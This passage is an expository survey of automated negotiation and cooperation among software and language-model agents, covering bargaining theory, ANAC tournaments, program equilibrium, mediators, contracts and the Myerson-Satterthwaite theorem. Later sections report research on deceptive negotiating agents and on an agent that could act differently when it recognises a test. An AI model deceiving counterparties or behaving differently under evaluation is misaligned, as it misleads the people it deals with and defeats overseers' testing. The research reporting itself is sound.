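Putting the second equation into the first gives x = 1 − δ_2(1 − δ_1·x), and therefore

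x = (1 − δ_2) / (1 − δ_1·δ_2)

Agent 2 accepts this first offer at once, so no surplus goes to waste.

Many other divisions would be stable if agents could make empty threats, such as vowing to reject anything below 99 percent. Rubinstein counted only equilibria in which each agent would actually carry out its threats, which leaves only one division. Rasmusen (2001) credits John Sutton with an easier proof than Rubinstein's. Let M be the most that agent 1 can get in any such equilibrium when it makes the offer. Agent 1 would never turn down an offer worth more than δ_1·M, so agent 2 can count on at least 1 − δ_1·M when it makes the offer. Agent 1 must therefore offer agent 2 at least δ_2(1 − δ_1·M), which leaves agent 1 with at most 1 − δ_2(1 − δ_1·M). Solving for M gives the same formula as an upper limit on agent 1's share. The mirror-image argument, which starts from the least agent 1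 can get, gives it as a lower limit too.

If both agents have a discount factor of 0.9, the first to make an offer gets 0.1/0.19, or 0.526, of the surplus. In the paper sale, the printer's agent would open at about 74.2 and the wholesaler's would accept. If the wholesaler's factor is only 0.8, the printer's share rises to 0.2/0.28, or 0.714, and the price drops to 68.6. Patience matters more here than moving first, since the less patient wholesaler gets only 0.357 even when it makes the opening offer.

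When software agents exchange offers quickly, it hardly matters who opens, but the side with the more patient principal still gets the larger share. Suppose 0.9 and 0.8 are the discount factors for a whole day and the agents exchange offers every second. The discount per offer is then tiny, and the printer gets about 0.68 whoever starts. If both sides are equally patient, the division approaches an even split, which is again the Nash solution.

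All this assumes that each agent knows the other's discount factor and limit, and trusts the other to reason in the same way. The wholesaler's actual script does none of these calculations, but a mistaken belief can waste surplus even between agents that do. Suppose the printer's agent believes that the wholesaler's factor is 0.8 when it is 0.9. It offers 68.6, a gain of 8.6 for the wholesaler. The wholesaler could refuse and make the next offer, gaining 15.8, which is worth 14.2 now, if the printer's agent has realized its mistake by then. So the wholesaler refuses, and the delay destroys a tenth of the surplus.

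### Concession by risk

Most people picture negotiation as two sides starting with high demands and gradually conceding. *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) sets out a formal version of this, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin named the *monotonic concession protocol*. Both agents announce a proposal at the same time. In each later round, an agent either makes a new proposal that is better for the other side or repeats its last one. They reach a deal as soon as one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other's own proposal would. If neither concedes in a round, the talks fail.

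These rules leave open who should concede and by how much. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had suggested an answer in 1930. Write x_i for agent i's current proposal and x_j for its opponent's, and compare what agent i would lose by giving in with what it would lose if the talks failed:

Z_i = (u_i(x_i) − u_i(x_j)) / u_i(x_i)

Z_i is the highest risk of failure that agent i should accept rather than concede. The agent with the lower Z concedes just enough to make the other agent's Z the lower one. If the two are equal, both agents concede.

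Suppose the carriers Ash and Birch must divide a bonus of 100 in whole units. Ash demands 80, which would leave Birch 20, and Birch demands 70, which would leave Ash 30. By giving in, Ash would lose 50 of its 80, or 0.625, and Birch would lose 50 of its 70, or 0.714. Ash concedes because it would lose the smaller fraction of its demand.

| Round | Ash demands | Birch demands | Ash's risk figure | Birch's risk figure | Who concedes |
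|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 0.625 | 0.714 | Ash |
| 2 | 69 | 70 | 0.565 | 0.557 | Birch |
| 3 | 69 | 68 | 0.536 | 0.544 | Ash |
| 4 | 67 | 68 | 0.522 | 0.515 | Birch |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 21 | 51 | 50 | 0.0196 | 0.0200 | Ash |
| 22 | 50 | 50 | | | Deal |

Ash has to concede a lot at first, because a demand of 70 would only make the two figures equal. The agents then take turns conceding 2 until they meet in the middle.

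They meet there because the risk rule compares Nash products in disguise. Multiplying out the condition that Ash's figure is no higher than Birch's gives

u_A(x_A) × u_B(x_A) ≤ u_A(x_B) × u_B(x_B)

The left side is the Nash product of Ash's proposal, and the right side is the Nash product of Birch's. In the first round the products are 80 × 20 = 1,600 and 30 × 70 = 2,100. The agent whose proposal has the lower product always gives way, so the product rises until it reaches its maximum. John Harsanyi made this connection in a 1956 paper, *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, and derived Zeuthen's rule from the assumption that each agent maximises its expected gain.

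The rule has a weak point at the last step. Suppose the bonus is 101 and both agents have come down to demanding 51. Their risk figures are now equal, so both should concede, and a coin toss then decides who gets the extra unit. But if Ash knows that Birch will concede, Ash can hold firm and take 51 for certain. If both try this, the talks fail over one unit. The agents can randomise at this step, which makes the strategy stable again, but they then sometimes fail to reach a deal.

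A bigger obstacle is that agents may not know each other's valuations. Ash can work out Birch's risk figure because both value money in the same way, but in a deal over delivery dates and paper quality, an agent may not even know which changes the other side would count as a concession. Recognizing a concession is easier than making one, since Birch needs only its own valuation to see whether Ash's new proposal is an improvement. Endriss also describes a one-step alternative in which each agent submits a single proposal and the one with the higher Nash product wins. This protocol is stable and efficient in theory, but someone must know both valuations to compute the products, and an agent can gain by misreporting its valuation to that arbiter.

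With more than two parties, "concession" becomes ambiguous. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) compares seven definitions, six of which guarantee that the talks end. The seventh requires only that a new proposal be better for at least one other agent, so an agent can alternate forever between two proposals that favour different opponents. Still, designers cannot just split such talks into pairs. Suppose three agents each hold their second-favourite item, and each one's favourite belongs to its left-hand neighbour and its least favourite to its right-hand neighbour. Every two-way swap leaves someone with their least favourite item, while a three-way exchange gives everyone their favourite.

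### Working strategies

Developers who could not count on knowing the other side's valuation wrote strategies that need only their own. In 1998 Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings described a family of them that is still in use. The simplest kind lowers its demands as the deadline approaches. If the wholesaler's agent opens at 100, will go down to its cost of 60 and has T rounds, its asking price in round t is

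p(t) = 100 − 40·(t/T)^(1/β)

β sets the speed of concession. At β = 1, the price drops by the same amount each round, as it does in the wholesaler's script. An agent with a β below 1 concedes very little until the deadline is near. *Reaching Unanimous Agreements Within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams* (2016) uses the field's name for this, "boulware". An agent with a β above 1 is a "conceder". With ten rounds, the prices are as follows.

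| Round | β = 0.2 (boulware) | β = 1 (linear) | β = 5 (conceder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 71.0 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 80.0 | 65.2 |
| 9 | 76.4 | 64.0 | 60.8 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

A boulware agent gets a better price from an opponent that concedes early. If its opponent also waits, they may have only the last round or two to find a deal. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings also described tactics that copy the opponent's concessions or respond to a shrinking resource, and an agent can combine several of them.

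A concession curve sets how much an agent asks for in total, but when there are several issues, many different offers are worth the same to the agent. It should send the one the other side will like best, which requires an *opponent model*, an estimate of the other side's preferences based on the offers that side has made. In the trade over goods A and B, agent 1 might notice that agent 2 keeps giving up units of A but holds on to B. Agent 1 can then offer all of B for all of A, a deal it would have taken much longer to find by conceding equally on both goods. Developers have built opponent models with Bayesian statistics and with machine learning.

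Negotiations among three or more parties usually follow the *stacked alternating offers protocol*. *Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols* (Festen, 2018) presents it as an extension of two-party turn-taking that keeps its fairness to each participant. The agents act in a fixed order, and each may accept the latest offer, replace it with a new one or leave. To reach a deal, all agents must accept the same offer.

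### A competition between independently built agents

No theorem covers a boulware script facing a learned policy under these rules, so researchers test such pairings in tournaments. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. Teams submit programs, and the organisers have each program negotiate with the others over a range of invented deals. An agent knows its own valuation and disagreement outcome but not its opponent's. The organisers score each agent mainly on its own gain. *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes a 2022 entry, reports that the league that year also measured the two agents' combined gain.

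The 2025 competition drew 142 researchers in 42 teams, according to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), in *[COMP25] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*. In its main league, one agent negotiated with several others in turn, and its score depended on the whole set of deals. In one scenario, the agent was a job hunter who could use only the best offer. In another, it was a buyer seeking a total of, for example, ten units from several sellers. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially, and several of the 17 entries had memory problems.

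Two agents tied for first place in ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025). RUFL, whose team leader was at Rutgers University, searched a tree of possible future deals to a limited depth and weighted the branches by probability. SAC Agent, from the University of Tehran, used a Faratin-type concession curve, and a program trained by reinforcement learning set how fast it conceded. The third-placed agent ignored future deals. The same protocol accommodated all three agents, even though their decision methods were quite different.

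Simple strategies have done surprisingly well. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) notes that most ANAC agents, including winners, follow hand-written rules. In the supply-chain league, agents run factories and bargain with suppliers and customers at the same time. In 2025, for the second year in a row, the league's winners relied more on rules of thumb about the market than on elaborate opponent models. The winner of the harder track refused any price below its expected production and storage costs. In the easier track, the 2024 winner was still at the top in 2025, whereas in earlier years since 2020 every finalist had been able to beat the previous year's winner.

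A strategy called MiCRO is a clearer example. It lists all possible deals from best to worst for itself. It offers the next deal on the list only if its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. Otherwise, it repeats an old offer. It accepts any offer at least as good for it as the worst one it is ready to make. It has no opponent model, no learning and no settings to tune. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that MiCRO came ninth of 19 in 2022 and second of 15 in 2023. The paper extends MiCRO to three parties by having it wait for the opponent that has conceded least. This version outperformed the ANAC winners of 2015, 2017 and 2018.

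MiCRO finished ninth, but a later analysis of the 2022 entries found that it was the best of them as an equilibrium strategy, meaning one that an agent has no reason to switch from to another entry when its opponent uses it too. A tournament average depends on the other entrants, and an agent can rank highly by exploiting weak ones that no sensible firm would use. For a company choosing an agent to face unknown but competent opponents, the equilibrium result is more useful than the ranking.

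MiCRO's inventors concluded that ANAC's traditional test deals may be too simple for sophisticated modelling to help. If so, the success of simple rules may not carry over to harder negotiations. ANAC's agents also have an advantage over many commercial ones, because the organisers give each one an exact valuation.

### What the rules secure and what they leave open

A protocol of this kind can guarantee three things whatever strategies the agents use. First, software can block illegal moves. Second, the talks end, either because the number of rounds is limited or because the agents run out of concessions, as they must under the two-party concession protocol when the number of possible deals is finite. An agent that stops responding could still stall the talks, so Endriss suggests counting a minute's silence as a refusal to concede. Third, no agent has to accept a bad deal, because each can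 refuse every offer or leave. This last guarantee protects the printing firm only if its agent knows the firm's limit.

Alternating offers do not guarantee efficiency. Yasser Mohammad, who helps to organise ANAC, argues in *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation* (2025) that the field has produced hundreds of strategies for alternating offers but no guarantees about how well they perform together. Alternating offers also reward stalling, because an opponent short of time may concede more. In some evaluations, more than 75 percent of offers were repeats. Agents may also explore too few deals, because the other side could accept an offer made only to test its reaction.

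Mohammad favors changing the rules of negotiation over further refining agents' strategies, and gives a protocol called TAU as an example. Under TAU, once an agent repeats an offer, it must keep repeating it, and a deal takes effect only when every agent has both proposed and accepted it. Mohammad describes an equilibrium strategy for TAU that finds a Pareto-optimal deal in a large class of negotiations without a mediator, even though neither side knows anything about the other's preferences. This recovers part of what truthful mechanisms offer, but only if both agents play the equilibrium strategy, and a firm that adopts TAU cannot make its opponent's language model play it.

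The rules do not secure honesty either, and ANAC's main league in 2026 rewarded dishonesty. Each agent had to estimate its opponent's preferences, and the two divided an extra point according to whose estimate was more accurate. The best possible deal was also worth one point, so an agent could earn as much by hiding its preferences and working out its opponent's as by bargaining. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) gives the example of Anna and Bart dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and knows that Bart likes bananas best. If she pretends to love bananas too, letting Bart have them looks like a sacrifice, and he may let her take all the apples and cherries in return. If she were honest, she might have to share the apples.

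ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026) lists 32 agents on the season's leaderboard as eligible for the official competition, and the organisers announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026. ANAC also held the first full edition of a league in which agents bargain with people, with separate awards for the agents' gains and for people's opinions of them. For 2027, in Kyoto, ANAC (2026) plans another league in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team against a third party. The deception league's rules forbade agents to store anything between negotiations, so an agent that Anna had fooled could not recognise her the next time or warn others. Firms that trade repeatedly can do both, so the tournament cannot show how much a firm would gain by deceiving a regular partner.

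## The case for binding commitments and readable agents

A firm that buys from the same supplier every month can punish cheating by taking its business elsewhere, but two strangers making a single deal cannot. Neither an auction nor an exchange of offers gives them a way to punish cheating, because both end once the parties agree. Suppose the printer's agent and the wholesaler's agent have settled on 75 for the pallet. The wholesaler can still ship damp paper, and the printer can invent a complaint to hold back money. Each must act before seeing what the other has done. In the table, "cooperate" means keeping to the deal and "defect" means cheating. Each cell gives the printer's payoff, then the wholesaler's.

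| | Wholesaler cooperates | Wholesaler defects |
|---|---|---|
| Printer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Printer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the wholesaler does, the printer gets more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The wholesaler is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 when both could have had 3. If there were a chance δ of another deal after each one, either firm could threaten to defect forever once the other defected. Cooperating would then be worth 3/(1 − δ) and defecting would be worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The threat therefore works if δ is at least one half, but in a one-off deal δ is zero.

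The third school proposes making promises binding. Because a program is a text, another program can read the rule it will follow, whereas a person who promises to cooperate "if you do" cannot show anyone the intention behind the promise. An agent can also delegate its move to a device it cannot overrule. People come closest to this with legal contracts. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats these as conditional commitments because each side commits to honour the contract if the other does.

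### Cooperating only with a copy

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. Suppose both firms submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both firms cooperate and each gets 3. If the wholesaler submits anything else, the printer's program defects and the wholesaler gets at most 1. Neither firm gains by switching to another program, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*.

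Tennenholtz also proved that longer programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game, that minimum is 1. Suppose the shared text makes the printer always cooperate and the wholesaler cooperate half the time. The printer then averages 1.5 and the wholesaler 4. This is still an equilibrium, because a printer that submits a different program gets at most 1. Commitment can therefore enforce a lopsided deal as well as a fair one, so the firms still have to bargain over which text to submit.

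The identical-text rule fails between heterogeneous agents, since a script and a language model have no text in common. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the rule is fragile even between near-copies, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment has no effect on how the program runs.

### Proving what the other program will do

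*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses proof instead of comparison. Its best-known program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects.

Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves the circle. If □P means "P is provable", the theorem is

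□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if the formal system can prove that P would be true if it were provable, then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. This reasoning uses only the two programs' texts, so the system can reproduce it. P is therefore provable, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The two texts can differ as long as both still implement the rule.

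A real program can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* (Andrew Critch, final version 2019) extends the result to programs that look only for proofs up to a set length. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of cooperation by computer, using about 159,000 lines of the proof language Lean. Their version of FairBot cooperates with itself if the length limit is large enough. No opponent can exploit it, because a sound formal system cannot prove that a defector will cooperate.

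*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) showed with several examples that small changes to such programs can have surprising effects. Two programs that cooperate *unless* they can prove the other will defect end up defecting against each other, by the same circular argument, even though their rule looks friendlier than FairBot's. Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when this trusting program meets the suspicious FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every valid proof into another valid proof, so the two must make opposite moves. Since nobody can exploit FairBot, it defects while the trusting program cooperates. In the paper deal, the suspicious firm would get 5 and the trusting one 0.

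Cooperation by proof requires the other program's complete source code, written in a language with an exact mathematical meaning, and a great deal of computing. Duclaux and colleagues call the search for a proof finite but impractical, and they got their results by proving how the programs behave instead of running them. Glass's *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. Analyzing the code went so badly that the top three entries ignored it and played at random.

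### Running the other program

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids proofs by having a program simulate its opponent. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. If both firms submit this program, each simulation may start another, but each level has a chance ε of ending the chain. With ε at 0.1, a chain has ten levels on average. The last level cooperates, every level above copies that move, and both firms get 3. Oesterheld compares this with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

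The payoffs show how large ε can be. Suppose the wholesaler switches to a program that cooperates with probability q. The printer's program then cooperates with probability r = ε + (1 − ε)q, and the wholesaler's expected payoff is

1 + 4r − q − qr

With ε at 0.1, the wholesaler's expected payoff is 1.4 if it always defects, about 2.4 if it cooperates half the time, and 3 if it always cooperates. Always cooperating is its best choice for any ε up to one third.

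To simulate its opponent, a program needs a working copy of it and time to run it, but doesn't need to analyze how it works. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) suggests treating language model prompts as the programs. Two firms that use the same public model could then swap prompts, and each could run the other's agent. With three players, the method may not stop, because a program that simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which is more than one when ε is below one half.

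Agents that cooperate by different methods also need to cooperate with each other, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether they can. In principle, a program that searches for proofs can cooperate with one that simulates its opponent. If there were a proof that both cooperate, the first would find it and cooperate, and the second would copy that move. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, it follows that both cooperate.

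Readable agents create a problem in bargaining, though, because a printing firm that could run the wholesaler's script would learn its final asking price and wait for it. Firms would have to disclose only the part of an agent that carries out their commitments and keep their price limit in a separate, private part.

### Letting a mediator move for both sides

A *mediator* is a third party that follows a published rule to act for any agent that chooses to delegate its decision. Suppose the rule is to cooperate for both firms if both delegate, and to defect for a firm that delegates alone. The table gives the printer's payoff.

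| Printer's choice | Wholesaler delegates | Wholesaler cooperates on its own | Wholesaler defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the other choices, and it is strictly better when the wholesaler delegates too. The printer's agent can therefore delegate without predicting what the wholesaler's agent will do, much as it can bid honestly in a second-price auction without predicting the other bids. Nobody has to read any code, because the mediator acts only on who has delegated. A language model and a script can use the mediator equally well.

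The mediator must control the firms' moves, for example by holding both the payment and the paper until it has checked them. Its users must also trust whoever runs it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even with a mediator, because if each firm expects the other to bypass the mediator and defect, neither gains by delegating.

### Contracts with transfers

A contract changes the payoffs instead of the moves. Suppose the firms agree that if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector pays the cooperator 3.

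| | Wholesaler cooperates | Wholesaler defects |
|---|---|---|
| Printer cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Printer defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now each firm's best choice whatever the other does, as it would be with any transfer above 2. The contract is budget-balanced, and if both firms respond to it sensibly, neither pays the transfer. It also protects each firm against the other's mistakes. A firm that cooperates gets 3 even if the other's agent defects, whereas a firm that delegated to the mediator would get only 1.

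The contract should take effect only if both sides accept it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that letting each side commit to payments separately does not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone must also be able to tell whether the paper was damp, and the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating, which the other side may not know. If the wholesaler could secretly get 10 by shipping damp paper, a transfer of 3 would not deter it, because it would still keep 7.

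### Comparing the mechanisms on language models

Tewolde and colleagues tested six language-model agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game about paying for a shared good, a trust game in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns, and a game in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points and matched the agents in every combination, for more than 50,000 decisions in all.

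They compared the plain games with four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners but could see a new partner's past moves and, in one version, the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, the group voted on the proposals, and everyone played under the winner. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after a simulated process in which models that earn more become more common.

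| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' records | 0.227 | not measured |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.321 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost all the time. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can each make cooperation an equilibrium in these games. Where the game repeats, this requires a high enough chance of further rounds. The large differences in the scores must therefore come from how the models used the mechanisms. GPT-4o scored only 0.243 under mediation. It sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

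The models were fairly good at designing rules. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 percent of the mediators they proposed made delegation an equilibrium, though the rate was lower in the other two games. One good proposal was often enough, since the whole group could adopt it. In a heterogeneous group, a weak model can therefore benefit from a contract that a stronger one wrote.

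Contracts benefited some models more than others. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557 and the researchers thought it was sometimes too nice. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, lead researcher Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies to these particular implementations. Contracts may have done well because they state the new incentives outright, whereas reputation requires a model to interpret a history. The games also gave every player the full table of payoffs, and firms negotiating over paper would not have that information.

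### Mediating the choice of agent

Firms face a similar dilemma before any negotiation starts, when they decide which agents to deploy. Madmon and Tennenholtz study mediators for this decision in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. In their main example, two firms each choose a strong, costly model or a cheap one for contract bargaining. The second firm can also add a tool that looks up market prices, which helps it claim a larger share. The payoffs are invented for illustration and include the cost of each design.

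| Designs | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, firm 2 adds the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Without intervention, the firms end up in the first row, although both would prefer the second. If the platform bans the tool, they move to the third row, which has the highest total. But the ban lowers the second firm's payoff by 0.05, so the platform must have the power to impose it. A mediator that firms join voluntarily could reach the second row. It would deploy the strong models if both firms delegated to it. If only one delegated, the mediator would use that firm's design from the first row. A firm that stayed out could then get at most 3.90, so both would join, though the first firm would gain only 0.01.

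Madmon and Tennenholtz also show how a promise of money can influence firms' choices without anyone being paid. Two firms must choose between natural language and a structured format for their agents' messages. The payoffs are 5 and 3 if both choose natural language, 3 and 5 if both choose the structured format, and −2 each if their choices differ. The mediator promises 8 to any firm that chooses natural language when the other does not. Natural language is then the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing. The promise works only if the firms believe that the mediator could pay.

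### Models that read each other's rules

Language models can read ordinary code and judge what it will probably do without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced class names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that make random choices.

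In the next experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other, with the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs as the paper deal. Some copies were told to maximise their payoff honestly, some to use deception where it helped, and some just to maximise their payoff. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In simulated selection, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, those told just to maximise their payoff displaced both other types. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and then relied mainly on past play. Each program played ten moves in a row, so much of the cooperation may be due to repetition rather than readable code.

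Glass ran a one-shot test of strategies written in plain English. In each pairing, the first player could keep 60 or split it equally with the second. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' strategies and applied the first player's to make the choice. Of the nine strategies, sharing only with players that would share in return scored highest, at 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. When that strategy was paired with itself, sharing and taking were both consistent with the rule, and the judge chose sharing. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions. These results are encouraging for readable rules, but the judge carried out every strategy as written, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another.

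### When the text shown is not the agent that acts

That gap is the main objection to this school. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes as incomprehensible to other agents. A firm could publish a short, readable rule instead, but then deploy something else. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but makes any move the player chooses, the only stable outcomes in which players do not randomise are those of the original game without readable programs. In the paper deal, if the printer's agent cooperated after reading the wholesaler's rule, the wholesaler could swap in a defecting agent behind the same text and get 5 instead of 3. Testing the agent beforehand does not help if the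 agent can tell a test from a real deal.

One reply is to make the published text the agent. Lin and colleagues have a language model write a program in ordinary source code and revise it in response to the other side's code, and the program then plays the game. Their tests covered games in which the players' interests mostly align, so they do not show whether such programs cooperate when they could gain by defecting. But if a shared host runs exactly the code that each side submitted, as in Tennenholtz's original setting, a firm cannot secretly substitute another agent. The drawbacks are that a fixed program lacks much of a language model's flexibility during the talks and that the firms must trust the host.

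Agents may also not need to see everything about each other to cooperate. In simulations with eight simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity each program could remove. Programs that required 80 percent confidence before cooperating all defected when they could remove 47 percent of the uncertainty, and reached full cooperation at 48 percent. Less cautious programs needed much less information, but those that demanded certainty needed full transparency. These programs interpreted their information correctly, but language models may not. In a follow-up to CoopEval that Tewolde describes, models cooperated more when told that their partner was similar to them, but it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or was random.

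Mediators and contracts avoid the objection more directly because they bind an agent's actions and leave its reasoning private. This suits A2A, where agents normally don't reveal their internal workings. If a mediator already holds the printer's 75, the wholesaler doesn't need to know whether a script or a language model deposited it.

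## What private information costs, and when lying pays

Escrow makes both firms keep a bargain but doesn't help them reach one. The printer's agent still knows only its own limit of 90, and the wholesaler's agent only its cost of 60. Under the halfway rule from the opening example, both have reason to misstate these figures, though doing so risks losing the sale. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule can get the truth from both sides and let every worthwhile sale go ahead without outside money.

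### The theorem and why it holds

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider one seller with a single indivisible item and one buyer. Each knows its own valuation and treats the other's as random. They make three assumptions:

- The two valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere in its range, without gaps.
- The ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
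- Both sides care only about their expected gain in money.

Under these assumptions, no protocol has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider adds money. This is true even though the requirements are mild. Honesty only has to be the best strategy on average against an honest opponent, and an agent may lose on a particular deal as long as it doesn't expect to.

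To see why, measure prices in hundreds, and suppose that the printer's value v and the wholesaler's cost c are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider rules under which both sides report honestly. A printer with value v could pretend that its value is slightly lower, v − ε. It would then buy as often and pay as much as a printer whose value really is v − ε, but each purchase would be worth ε more to it. To keep it honest, the rule must leave it a gain that is larger by at least ε times the chance of a sale. Adding up these steps from 0 to v gives the least it must expect to gain:

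U(v) ≥ ∫₀^v P(t) dt

Here P(t) is the chance that a printer with value t buys. If every worthwhile sale goes ahead, that printer buys whenever the cost is below t, so P(t) = t and U(v) must be at least v²/2. That amount is the whole surplus a printer with value v can expect to create, because the cost is below v with probability v and the average gain is then v/2. By the same argument, the wholesaler must also receive the whole surplus. The surplus averages 1/6, so the two sides together need 1/3, and an outsider has to supply the other 1/6.

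For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest sufficient subsidy is

∫ F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)) dt

taken over the range where the valuations overlap. F_S(t) is the chance that the cost is below t, and 1 − F_B(t) is the chance that the value is above it.

The VCG rule has exactly this shortfall, because the buyer pays only the seller's cost while the seller receives the buyer's full value. The organiser covers the difference, which averages 1/6, the same as the average gain from trade. The formula shows that no cheaper scheme could secure every worthwhile sale.

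The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem depends on its assumptions. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale, but the theorem applies again if there is even a small chance of values in between. A fixed price also works if the ranges don't overlap, as when the buyer's value is certainly above 80 and the seller's cost certainly below 70. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an extra unit of money is always worth the same to a trader, and find that efficient trade is sometimes possible. Their result matters more for a person buying a house than for a firm buying one pallet of paper.

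### How much surplus the best rules recover

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium under the halfway rule in which both sides misstate their figures. The wholesaler asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the printer bids 2v/3 + 1/12.

The printer's half is easy to check. Asking prices are equally likely to fall anywhere from 1/4 to 11/12. If the printer raises its bid b by a tiny amount, it wins over sellers who ask about b, and each such sale is worth v − b. But it also pays half of the increase in every sale it would have made anyway, which means with all the sellers who ask between 1/4 and b. At the best bid, the two effects balance:

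v − b = (b − 1/4)/2

This gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12, as claimed. Under the two formulas, a sale takes place only if the printer's value exceeds the wholesaler's cost by at least 1/4. In the paper sale, the printer would bid 68.3 and the wholesaler would ask for 65, so they would trade at 66.7. If the cost were 70, the wholesaler would ask for 71.7, which is more than the bid, and the firms would miss a gain of 20.

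The equilibrium loses 44 percent of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the smallest gains, so the expected surplus is 9/64, which is 84 percent of the maximum of 1/6.

No protocol of any kind does better in this case. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, restate the condition that a rule must meet to pay for itself. Averaged over the sales that go ahead, the following quantity must not be negative:

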